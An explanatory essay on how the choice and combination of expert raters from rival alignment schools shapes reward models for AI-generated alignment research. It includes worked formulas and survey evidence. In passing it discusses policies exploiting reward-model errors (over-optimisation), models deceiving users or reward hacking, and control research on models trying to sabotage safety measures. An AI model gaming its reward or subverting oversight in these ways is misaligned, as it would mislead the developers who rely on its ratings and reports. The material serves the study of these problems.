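# Choosing and combining raters from rival schools of alignment research when training reward models

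## How expert ratings become a reward for AI-produced alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. It includes theory about systems that nobody has built yet and experiments on existing language models. An experiment might provoke a model into deceiving its user, then test ways to stop it. Several AI companies want AI systems to take over much of this work. One way to train a system to do it is to have experts rate its proposals and papers, and to reward it for high ratings. But experts disagree about which alignment research is worth doing, so whoever picks them and combines their scores influences what kind of research the system will produce.

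### Why automate alignment research

The field is small. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many did by 2025. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI systems may soon do most of the work of making AI more capable. If making AI safe still depends on a few slow humans by then, he argues, they will probably run out of time unless someone holds capabilities back. He therefore recommends aiming first for AI that safely does alignment research at the level of the top human experts. That AI could then help to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

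*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides evidence that the speed-up has begun. According to the summary in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster on benchmarks since October 2025 than before, and AI perhaps accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

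AI already does parts of alignment research. Leike (2026), who heads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude, the company's language model, now produced almost all research code and did most of the transcript reading. He was less sure about research taste, the sense of which questions and results matter, because nobody knows how to evaluate taste reliably.

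*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding which directions a body of research should take is one of the paper's examples of a fuzzy task that is also hard to supervise.

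A benchmark can score work on some alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, each with an automatic score. Experienced researchers had supplied ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Someone also has to choose or build the benchmark, and a proposal on a new question usually comes without one, so a person has to read the proposal and judge how good it is.

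### The training loop

The training loop begins with a language model, called the policy, that can already write passable research. The policy writes two or more answers to a request, such as a request to plan the first experiment for a proposal. Raters, who can be people or models standing in for them, then score each answer or pick the better of two. The rater pool is all the raters whose judgments are used in training.

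Training a policy takes far more judgments than experts have time to give, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict them. Where raters compare pairs, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns choices into scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give it in the standard form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

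Here R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's scores for the two pieces. Suppose plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 1. Then R(B) − R(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. During training, the developers start from the raters' choices and adjust the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If raters pick A over B 73 times in 100, the best fit puts A one point above B. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so a gap of one point can mean that every rater leaned mildly towards A, or that 73 raters were certain of A and 27 were certain of B.

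Next comes reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version that Wolf and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

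where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the original one assign to answer y, given request x. The constant β sets how heavily drift counts.

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and it learned from answers that the policy wrote before training. As training goes on, the policy writes answers unlike those, and some of them score well because of the reward model's mistakes. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called over-optimisation. The usual remedy is to pause training, collect ratings of the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and resume.

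Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of that cycle on a general instruction-following task, using one large reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, although most methods gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds, instead of only the latest, helped a great deal. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every design they tried. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

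New ratings cannot correct the raters' own errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when work is hard to check, human approval does not establish that it is correct, and training on approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### The loop applied to alignment research

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran this loop on alignment research. Their policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They used about 300 research proposals for training and 60 for testing, all from earlier batches of two fellowship programmes, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and the Anthropic Fellows Program for Safety Research. For each proposal, Haiku had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly and feasible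 for one full-time researcher in about a week.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a long critique of each plan and then scored the plan from 0 to 100, where 0 was what an uninformed outsider might write, 50 was the level of the median alignment researcher and 100 was that of a world-class one. Because the model could grade as many plans as the experiment needed, Ye and Benton could measure what almost unlimited expert time would achieve, and then how much of that improvement a limited amount of expert time could produce.

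Training Haiku directly on Opus's scores raised the average score by 18 points and took up to the order of 100,000 graded plans. Further training made Haiku's output collapse into repetitive patterns, so the run was stopped at the 18-point gain, which was treated as the ceiling. Every cheaper method was judged by the share of that gain it recovered.

| Method | Share of the 18-point gain | Expert samples |
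|---|---|---|
| Train directly on the expert's scores | 100% (by definition) | up to the order of 100,000 |
| Train on Haiku's own scores | 39% | only spot checks to decide when to stop |
| Improve the policy's instructions, without training it | 25% | hundreds to thousands |
| Give Haiku, as grader, a rubric drawn from the expert's critiques | about 35% | about 30 times fewer than direct training |
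| Fine-tune Haiku, as grader, on the expert's critiques and scores | 100% | about 10 times fewer than direct training |

The baseline in the second row is surprisingly strong. Haiku, grading its own plans with the same prompt that Opus used, recovered about seven of the 18 points before over-optimisation began. Three rounds of rubrics did no better, and showing the grader a few worked examples of Opus's grading was also largely ineffective. Changing the reward model's weights did work. Ye and Benton fine-tuned Haiku to reproduce Opus's critiques and scores, trained the policy for 250 steps, collected new critiques of the current plans, and updated the reward model again. The smaller of their two successful runs started from 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 at each update.

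Ye and Benton also trained another model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Fine-tuning again did best. It recovered about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer samples than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. For the stories, they also compared types of expert feedback, which they do not report doing for alignment research. Training against a reward model that had learned only from the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, whereas a reward model that had learned only from the written critiques did as well as one that had learned from both. The critiques evidently contain much of the useful information, and a policy trained with them probably learns an expert's standards more thoroughly than it would from scores alone.

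Rating even a tenth of the samples would take a lot of expert time. Reading ten thousand plans at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, in a field of about 600 people. A version with human experts would probably have to use a small group of raters and rely on the reward model to apply their judgments to many more plans. Each rater would then have a lot of influence.

The results rest on one or two runs per method, and Ye and Benton call the stand-in expert a simplification. A larger limitation for studying rival views of alignment is that a single model, Opus, made up the whole rater pool. Repeated grades of the same story by Opus 4.1 had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but that variation is noise around one set of standards. All the proposals were also empirical, since the task demanded an experiment, and the grading prompt told Opus to draw on its expertise in empirical alignment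 research. A researcher who thinks that experiments on present models miss the real problem would have found no proposal to favor. The study is therefore good evidence that the loop can pass one expert's standards on to a policy, but it did not test what happens when two experts hold opposed standards.

### Schools

Alignment researchers hold opposed standards. According to Transformer, they lack a shared understanding even of the problem they are trying to solve. A school is a group of researchers who share assumptions about where AI risk comes from and what counts as progress against it.

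Much of the disagreement is about the value of empirical research, which people check mainly by experiment, and conceptual research, which they check mainly by argument. Carlsmith expects that AI systems can do a huge amount of empirical research fairly soon, and that this will help automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. Other researchers think empirical methods are inadequate for solving the alignment problem. Carlsmith reviews common arguments for this view in an appendix and does not find them decisive.

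This section simplifies the dispute into two schools, though researchers often hold some of both views. The experimental school values experiments on existing models because these are the only systems anyone can test, while the theoretical school values theory about future systems because it expects the dangerous ones to differ from today's in important ways.

Suppose a policy writes two papers. One reports a training method that halves the rate at which a current model deceives its users. The other argues that a certain way of training would give a far more capable system a reason to deceive. A rater from the experimental school prefers the first paper and may doubt that anyone could ever check the second. A rater from the theoretical school prefers the second because they think the first reduces deception without addressing its cause. The two raters might still disagree after reading both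 papers more carefully.

Part of Ye and Benton's analysis helps to show what follows if only one of these raters counts. They wanted to know when training on an imperfect reward model raises the expert's score. To a first approximation, a small amount of training on scorer 1 changes the average score from scorer 2 by

η · E[R₂ · A₁]

where R₂ is the second scorer's score for an answer and η is the size of the training step. A₁ is how far the first scorer places that answer above or below the average for the same request. They applied this to a reward model and an expert, but the derivation works for any two scorers, including two schools. If the theoretical school tends to give lower scores to the papers that the experimental school rates above average, training on the experimental school's ratings pushes the theoretical school's scores down. The approximation is rough. In their own runs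 it erred on the optimistic side, often predicting a gain while the expert's score was actually falling.

Nobody appears to have published a system trained on ratings from rival schools of alignment research. The closest published work may be *TIGER* (2026), which trained personalised reward models on the ratings of two human researchers and three language models. Much of the evidence on how to handle disagreement between schools therefore has to come from other fields. A developer who wants to turn expert ratings of alignment research into a reward still has to decide whose ratings to count and how to combine them when they conflict.

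## How the choice of raters sets the research agenda

To choose raters, a developer first needs an overview of the schools. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers public work from the year to the end of November 2025 and groups it into about 70 agendas, lines of work that may each span many papers and organisations. For most agendas, the review gives a theory of change, which explains how the work would make AI safer if it succeeded. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and mostly found work that was ready to write up as a paper, so the review probably misses some early theory.

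### What the schools assume

Eight of the agendas show how much the assumptions differ. The last column gives the standards of progress that each agenda's theory of change implies, because Arb Research did not record what the researchers themselves count as progress.

| Agenda | What its researchers assume | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: training a model towards better outputs | Progress in AI will be fairly smooth, and models will find it hard to deceive people without practice | Current models behave better |
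| Control: getting useful work from models that may be hostile | Early powerful models may try to subvert safety measures | A set-up prevents sabotage and still gets the work done |
| Mechanistic interpretability: reverse-engineering a model's internal computation | Knowing how a model computes helps people predict what it will do in new situations | Researchers describe a component and show that it causes a behaviour |
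| Evaluations: testing what models can and tend to do | Companies and regulators can act in time if they know what models are capable of | A test reliably detects a dangerous capability |
| Debate: AIs argue in front of a weaker judge | True claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones | Judges reach correct answers about work they could not check alone |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: proving that outputs meet a specification | People can write a formal definition of safety and a model of the world | The output comes with a quantitative guarantee |
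| Agent foundations: the mathematics and philosophy of agency | Safe design of a very powerful system requires a rigorous theory of agents first | Definitions, impossibility results and necessary conditions |
| Multi-agent theory: modelling how AIs interact | Strategic AIs may first emerge among many other AIs | A model predicts how groups of AIs behave |

This table reflects the split between an experimental and a theoretical school, but that split hides disagreements within each school. Researchers in iterative alignment and in control both experiment on today's models, but iterative alignment researchers expect deception to be hard for a model, while control researchers plan for a model that is already attempting it. Arb Research also classed agendas by the difficulty of the alignment problem they address, and put control in the worst-case class. Agent foundations is also in that class,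 so a control researcher may share a theorist's pessimism and still prefer experimental work.

Interpretability researchers also disagree among themselves. A Google DeepMind team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable features, and gave that work lower priority. In the same year, Arb Research counted 44 outputs in sparse coding, the agenda built around such methods, more than in any other interpretability agenda. A paper that improves sparse autoencoders would probably get quite different scores from the DeepMind team than from researchers who work on sparse coding. A pool of ten experimental raters could therefore still represent a narrow range of views.

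### What researchers say they value

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found various research directions. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by standard work on current models (such as fine-tuning and removing deception), plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theory. They generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

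The second result suggests a problem with training a reward model on these respondents' ratings. Raters score one paper at a time, so a rater who gives an interpretability paper an 8 cannot also indicate that the field already has enough of them. A policy trained on these ratings would probably write more of what the respondents liked, even though they doubted that the field's current mix of research was enough.

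Respondents also predicted their colleagues' ranking of research directions accurately. They did worse on other questions. For example, most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. Since researchers know which directions are popular, a rater can easily give the score the field would expect, and a developer could not tell that score from an independent judgment.

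The sample was skewed, since nearly all respondents came through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Berg and colleagues work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment. They warned readers not to conclude that people should stop doing theory.

A newer survey found a similar order of priorities by a different method. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research. The survey team multiplied the two ratings to score each area's promise out of 25. Practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theory. Forecasting AI capabilities came top, and six of the ten leading areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

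The formula affects that ranking. If one area gets 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, it scores 10, while an area that gets 4 and 3 scores 12, so the less important area ranks higher. The experts judged tractability over two years with $10 million, and *Expert Survey* lists eight areas that they rated highly important but not tractable on that scale. A school whose work takes decades would score badly even if every rater thought the work important. The questions a developer asks can therefore favour one school regardless of who the raters are.

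### Whether raters favour their own school

Surveys measure opinions of research directions in general. Experiments on peer review can test whether a reviewer's allegiances change the score they give a particular piece of work, although the main experiments were done in fields other than alignment.

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures but reported different results. Reviewers favoured positive results over negative and mixed ones. Mahoney attributed this to confirmatory bias, the tendency to believe evidence that supports one's own views and dismiss evidence that does not.

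Reviewers may also prefer positive results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals assessed versions of a paper that differed only in the main finding. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with a positive finding, found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and scored the methods higher in the positive version, although they were identical. The trial did not set rival schools against each other, so part of what Mahoney measured may be a general preference for positive results.

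Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, separated the content of a claim from its source by showing 15 statements to 2,425 economists in 19 countries and randomly varying the name attached to each. Participants saw the name of a mainstream economist, the name of a less mainstream or non-mainstream economist, or no name. Agreement fell by 7.3% when the name changed from mainstream to non-mainstream, and it fell for 12 of the 15 statements. Yet 82% of participants said that people should judge a statement on its content alone.

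Removing the name lowered agreement by 11.3%, more than replacing it with a non-mainstream one did. Much of the effect may therefore come from deference to famous names in general, so the first figure is weaker evidence of loyalty to a school than it appears. The effect also varied with economists' research area and the country where they earned their doctorate, in patterns that Javdani and Chang consider consistent with ideological bias.

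Alignment raters would probably be less influenced by an author's reputation, because a paper by an AI system has no famous author and a developer can hide where it came from. Hiding the source would not change what a rater thinks of the content, so a theorist may still give an anonymous paper about an experiment a low score.

### How the mix decides which paper wins

Suppose the policy writes an experiment and a theorem. Raters from the experimental school give the experiment 8 and the theorem 5, while raters from the theoretical school give the experiment 4 and the theorem 9. The developer averages all the scores. If p is the share of raters from the experimental school, the averages are

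Experiment: 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p

Theorem: 5p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 4p

The experiment wins if 4 + 4p is greater than 9 − 4p, which means p must be above 5/8. In a pool of 16 raters, the experiment and the theorem tie at 6.5 when ten raters are experimental and six are theorists. Replacing one rater with a member of the other school breaks the tie by 6.75 to 6.25, in favor of the theorem if the new rater is a theorist and the experiment if the new rater is experimental.

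The threshold is above one half because the theoretical school scores the two papers five points apart and the experimental school only three. The theorists may care more about the difference, or they may just use more of the scale. If each rater picked a favourite instead and the developer counted the votes, the experiment would need only a bare majority.

One appointment to a panel of 16 could therefore decide whether the trained system favours experiments or theorems.

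A 2026 survey showed how much the make-up of a real panel can matter. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, privately polled a panel of 14 researchers on 14 statements. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) then invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to answer too, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*.

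The panel and the wider community differed most on the statement that, at the margin, AI work on s-risks is more important than work on x-risks. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, while x-risks, or existential risks, include human extinction. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the wider community −1.2. The panel was also badly split, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

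CaML named the panel's members and acknowledged that most focused on s-risks, but did not explain how it had selected them. In a comment on the results, Howie Lempel counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, one who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one other who was unusually concerned with suffering. He argued that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on such topics, and that the caveat belonged somewhere more prominent than the end of the report. CaML accepted the point but defended including people who had thought deeply about the subject.

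The number of panel members focused on suffering could determine whether the average rating is positive or negative. Suppose seven of the 14 were focused on suffering, and the other seven averaged −1.2, like the wider community. For the whole panel to average +1.2, the first seven must have averaged +3.6. If only one member had been focused on suffering, and had also given +3.6, the panel would have averaged about −0.9.

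The defence still has some force. People who know a subject well often chose it because they think it important, so a developer who wants raters qualified to judge a theorem will mostly find theorists. The wider community was not a neutral standard for comparison either, because CaML advertised the poll on LessWrong and elsewhere, but people could answer only on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Ways to set the mix

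The easiest way to fill a pool of raters is to take whoever is available, as Berg and colleagues did with their forum post. This assumes that willingness to rate is unrelated to a person's school. That is doubtful when a company recruits raters from its own staff, since people tend to join a company whose research they believe in.

A developer could instead recruit raters from each school in proportion to its size. This treats size as evidence of merit, although size also depends on past funding and hiring. One possible measure of size is the number of outputs in the review by Arb Research, which contains about 770 outside its lists for individual companies. Theory accounts for 65 of them, or roughly 8%, though some works may appear twice. If all the raters from outside theory rated like the experimental school, the experiment in the example would win by 7.7 to 5.3. Training on such ratings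 would add to the larger school's output, which might narrow the field over time.

A headcount would require deciding who belongs to the field. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense", mostly in teams that refine commercial models. That is close to Transformer's count of about 600 people for the whole field, so including those teams could change the mix enormously. A developer might draw the boundary wider still, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did when it surveyed 111 AI experts, including academics and industry professionals as well as safety researchers.

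Giving each school the same number of raters would protect small schools. With two schools, the theorem then wins by 7 to 6. This method assumes that every school on the list deserves an equal hearing, but someone has to decide which schools to list. Arb Research sorts research agendas under seven broad headings, one of which is theory. With one seat per heading, theory would have 14% of the seats instead of half, and the experiment would win again if the other six raters rated like the experimental school. A school could also gain seats by splitting in two.

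Another option is to give each school seats according to the developer's credence in it, meaning the probability the developer assigns to that school being right. A developer who is 70% confident in the experimental school would give it 70% of the seats, and the experiment would win by 6.8 to 6.2. The result is the score the developer should expect, assuming that one of the two schools is right, that its ratings are correct, and that a point means the same to both schools. But the developer usually has a school too. A company that believes in experiments will give most of the seats to people who agree with it, and the outside raters will have little power to correct that belief.

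*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes that developers choose the mix openly. The developer specifies which groups sit on a jury and in what proportions, and a model predicts how individual members would judge each item. Gordon and colleagues designed the method for tasks such as identifying toxic comments, so applying it to research would be an extrapolation. Its main advantage is that a developer could recalculate the result for a different jury without recruiting anyone new. In the example, publishing the results for several juries would show that the winner changes at 62.5%. The method does not determine which jury is right, and it assumes that raters fit the groups the developer assigns them to. A control researcher who shares a theorist's pessimism might not fit either school, although a developer could try to infer the groups from the ratings instead.

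## Why ratings favour research with measurable results

A policy can learn to prefer experiments even when its raters are drawn evenly from rival schools and none of them is prejudiced against theory. People judge experiments more accurately than theory, so a developer who gives less weight to inaccurate ratings will reward a good experiment more than an equally good piece of theory.

### Empirical and conceptual research

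Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Work that tries to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test for sycophancy, is the easiest to evaluate. What he calls normal science is harder. There, people ask whether an experiment was well run and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He counts most empirical alignment research as normal science. Conceptual research, which for him also includes philosophy and futurism, is the hardest.

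Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. He counts relativity as normal science rather than conceptual research, even though it was a huge conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He counts mathematics as normal science too. Much alignment theory therefore mixes the two categories. A reader can check a theorem about agents line by line, but only argument can settle whether its definition of an agent fits any AI that someone will build. Carlsmith classes attempts to formalise agency as conceptual research, along with the 2018 proposal to make AI safe through debate. Work can also change category. As models improved, researchers could test some ideas about deception and oversight that had once been purely theoretical.

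Carlsmith considers people's record of evaluating conceptual research fairly weak, because disagreements in conceptual fields are common and persistent. Philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, but he thinks their disagreement is still a reason for pessimism. Ratings of a conceptual paper will probably vary more than ratings of an experiment.

Raters can also all be wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgment of it is systematically flawed. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, so a panel of them would probably have approved a paper that assumed it existed. Physicists eventually gave it up because of experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of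 1905. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a similar mistake, because they might discover it only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

Some aspects of experiments are also hard to judge. Nobody can safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers measure substitutes, such as performance on honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues class that judgment as hard to supervise. A rater can correctly see that a method halved a model's deception score and still be wrong about whether it would work on a far more capable system. So raters are probably much more reliable on experiments than on theory when the developer asks whether a paper supports its claims, but that advantage could mostly disappear when the developer asks how much the paper reduces the risk from future AI.

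### How noise lowers the reward for good theory

Suppose that experiments and theory papers are equally good on average, and that the quality of each kind follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rater's score r is the paper's true quality q plus a random error, also normal, with standard deviation s. The best estimate of quality from one score is then

E[q | r] = r / (1 + s²)

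The fraction 1/(1 + s²) is the rating's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Let s be 0.5 for experiments and 2 for theory. The reliabilities are then 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2. If the developer uses the best estimate as the reward, papers earn the following on average:

| True quality | Experiment | Theory paper |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
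| +1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

A theory paper of quality +2 receives half as much reward as an experiment of quality +1. The noise levels are invented for illustration, but theory would be under-rewarded to some extent whenever its ratings were noisier than those of experiments.

The discount makes sense for someone choosing among finished papers. Without it, about 19% of theory papers would score above +2, compared with 4% of experiments. But the true quality of those theory papers would average only about +0.6, while those experiments would average about +2.0.

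The same discount distorts training. Improving a theory paper by one point raises its reward by 0.2, while the same improvement to an experimental paper raises its reward by 0.8. A policy that can choose what to write and can do both well will learn to write experimental papers. If its experimental papers are bad, however, it can get a higher reward by writing equally bad theory, because the raters are less able to tell how bad the theory is.

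Collecting more data solves this problem for numerical scores, but not for comparisons between papers of the same kind. A reward model trained on enough numerical scores can learn the average score for each kind of paper, because random errors cancel out. When comparing two papers of the same kind that are one point apart, a rater with the noise levels above picks the better experiment about 92% of the time and the better theory paper about 64% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns those percentages into score gaps of about 2.5 and 0.6. More comparisons would measure both gaps more precisely, but the gap for theory would stay small. Comparing across kinds would help, since the same rater would pick a theory paper of quality +2 over an experiment of quality +1 about 69% of the time.

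Developers can also make the problem worse by removing training data on which raters disagree. For TASTE, a benchmark about judging AI safety research proposals, Anthropic asked researchers to score AI-written proposals from 1 to 5 and kept only pairs with high agreement. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs trustworthy answers, but a similar filter on training data could remove a lot of theory. With the noise levels above, two raters would agree on about 86% of pairs of experiments one point apart, but on only 54% of such pairs of theory papers.

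### Automated research on measurable failures

A developer can avoid noisy ratings by working only on problems that can be scored automatically. Chen and colleagues chose their ten alignment failures partly because many such failures already had public benchmarks. They contrasted these with problems that are harder to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the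 agents had never seen.

These results are good on the chosen problems, but the methods may have made the models worse in other ways. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The drops were within the margin of error, but the test was too small to rule out a real decline. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so the agents would have no score to improve on those.

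Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. If agents can produce measured results this cheaply while theory still needs hours of expert reading, measured work will probably make up a growing share of the field's output. The choice of problems can also raise that share before anyone rates a paper, as it did with Ye and Benton's proposals, which were all empirical.

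### Legible and illegible problems

Whether a bias towards measurable work does harm depends on what that work leaves out. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment before it is solved. If a problem is illegible, they may well allow deployment anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

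Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the problem that AI systems need to be competent at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research. It is hard to imagine a benchmark for philosophical competence that most philosophers would accept.

Dai calls a problem legible when the people who decide on deployment can understand it, whereas raters need to tell whether a piece of research is good. He expects the two to go together, since problems that leaders cannot understand are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders. If he is right, training on ratings would speed up the work that matters least. But his argument assumes that leaders would hold back a system with a known, unsolved problem. If competition led them to deploy it anyway, solving that problem would make the system safer without bringing deployment forward much.

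Dai also describes a counterargument that he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Work on a legible problem, such as aligning current models, may build the knowledge and skills needed for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable models. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Another defence of measurable work is that legibility is partly evidence of quality. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes judging tools for auditing AI systems by how much they help AI agents find problems in standard test models. In the comments, Marks argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show that an insight is real. The atomic physicists of 1945 did this by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.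 On this view, a theory that never leads to a result anyone can check probably deserves a lower score.

Richard Ngo replied to Marks that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. He also argued that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought his own could be a good one if researchers developed it properly. Their exchange leaves open whether success on today's test models predicts success on dangerous ones. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would be too unlike the cases of misalignment that concern him most.

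This dispute affects the formula for the reward, which so far has assumed that theory papers are as good as experiments on average. If the average quality of theory is m, the best estimate from one score becomes

m + 0.2 × (r − m)

When ratings are this noisy, 80% of the weight in the reward goes to m, the developer's estimate of how good theory usually is. A theory paper of quality +2 therefore earns an average reward of 0 if m is −0.5, but 1.2 if m is +1, which beats the experiment that earns 0.8. A developer could calculate m from the ratings, but the two schools disagree strongly about how good theory usually is, so the result would depend on who was in the pool.

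### Possible remedies

One remedy is to compare work only with other work of its type, which a developer could do by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of rewards for that type. In the example, this is about 0.89 for experiments and 0.45 for theory, so the theory paper of quality +2 and the experiment of quality +1 would both earn about 0.89. This halves the disadvantage, but a theory paper still has to be twice as far above average as an experiment to earn the same reward. Comparing only within types also discards any evidence that one type of work is better than the other, and can reward the policy for presenting a paper as whichever type is easier to do well in.

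Another remedy is to collect more ratings for the noisier type of research. With n independent ratings of a theory paper, the variance of the error in their average is 4/n, so the reliability is n/(n + 4). Four ratings give a reliability of 0.5, and sixteen give 0.8, the same as one rating of an experiment. If each rating takes half an hour, sixteen take eight hours of expert time.

Averaging more raters would help less if they shared the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all raters, averaging cannot remove it, so the reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The theory paper of quality +2 would then score at most about 0.67, still less than the 0.8 for the experiment. Asking several copies of one AI model to rate the paper would probably help even less, because copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

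Better judging could reduce the shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest selecting and training judges carefully, having agents point out the important decisions in their work, and using structured deliberation, though they expect these steps won't be enough. Carlsmith proposes testing evaluation methods by planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and checking whether a method helps people find them. This would show whether raters can find errors in an argument, but they could still misjudge whether its conclusion matters.

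The most direct remedy is to reserve a share of the policy's training and output for theory, say 30%, and reward that work only by comparing it with other theory. Easy experiments could then no longer displace theory. However, the reward would still be a poor guide to which theory is good, so over-optimisation would remain a risk. The developer would also have to decide how large the share should be.

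Before paying for sixteen ratings, a developer should find out why the ratings of theory are scattered. If half the raters consistently give a paper 9 and the other half consistently give it 4, more ratings will only produce a precise average that neither group agrees with. Asking raters to score some papers again after a few weeks would help to distinguish this kind of split from noise, where raters change their own scores. Raters who repeat their scores and still differ from one another probably have different standards.

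## Finding schools from rating patterns instead of declared affiliation

Once a developer knows that raters have lasting differences, the next step is to find out which raters share a standard. The developer can infer these groups, called latent schools, from how people rate, instead of asking raters which school they belong to or guessing from their jobs, because people with the same label often rate differently.

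### Why declared labels mislead

Many researchers hold mixed views, and people change their minds without changing their declared affiliation. The Google DeepMind team that gave sparse autoencoders lower priority still works on interpretability, but its members would probably rate a sparse autoencoder paper lower than they once did. Colleagues at one company may agree about what to build next but disagree about where the danger comes from.

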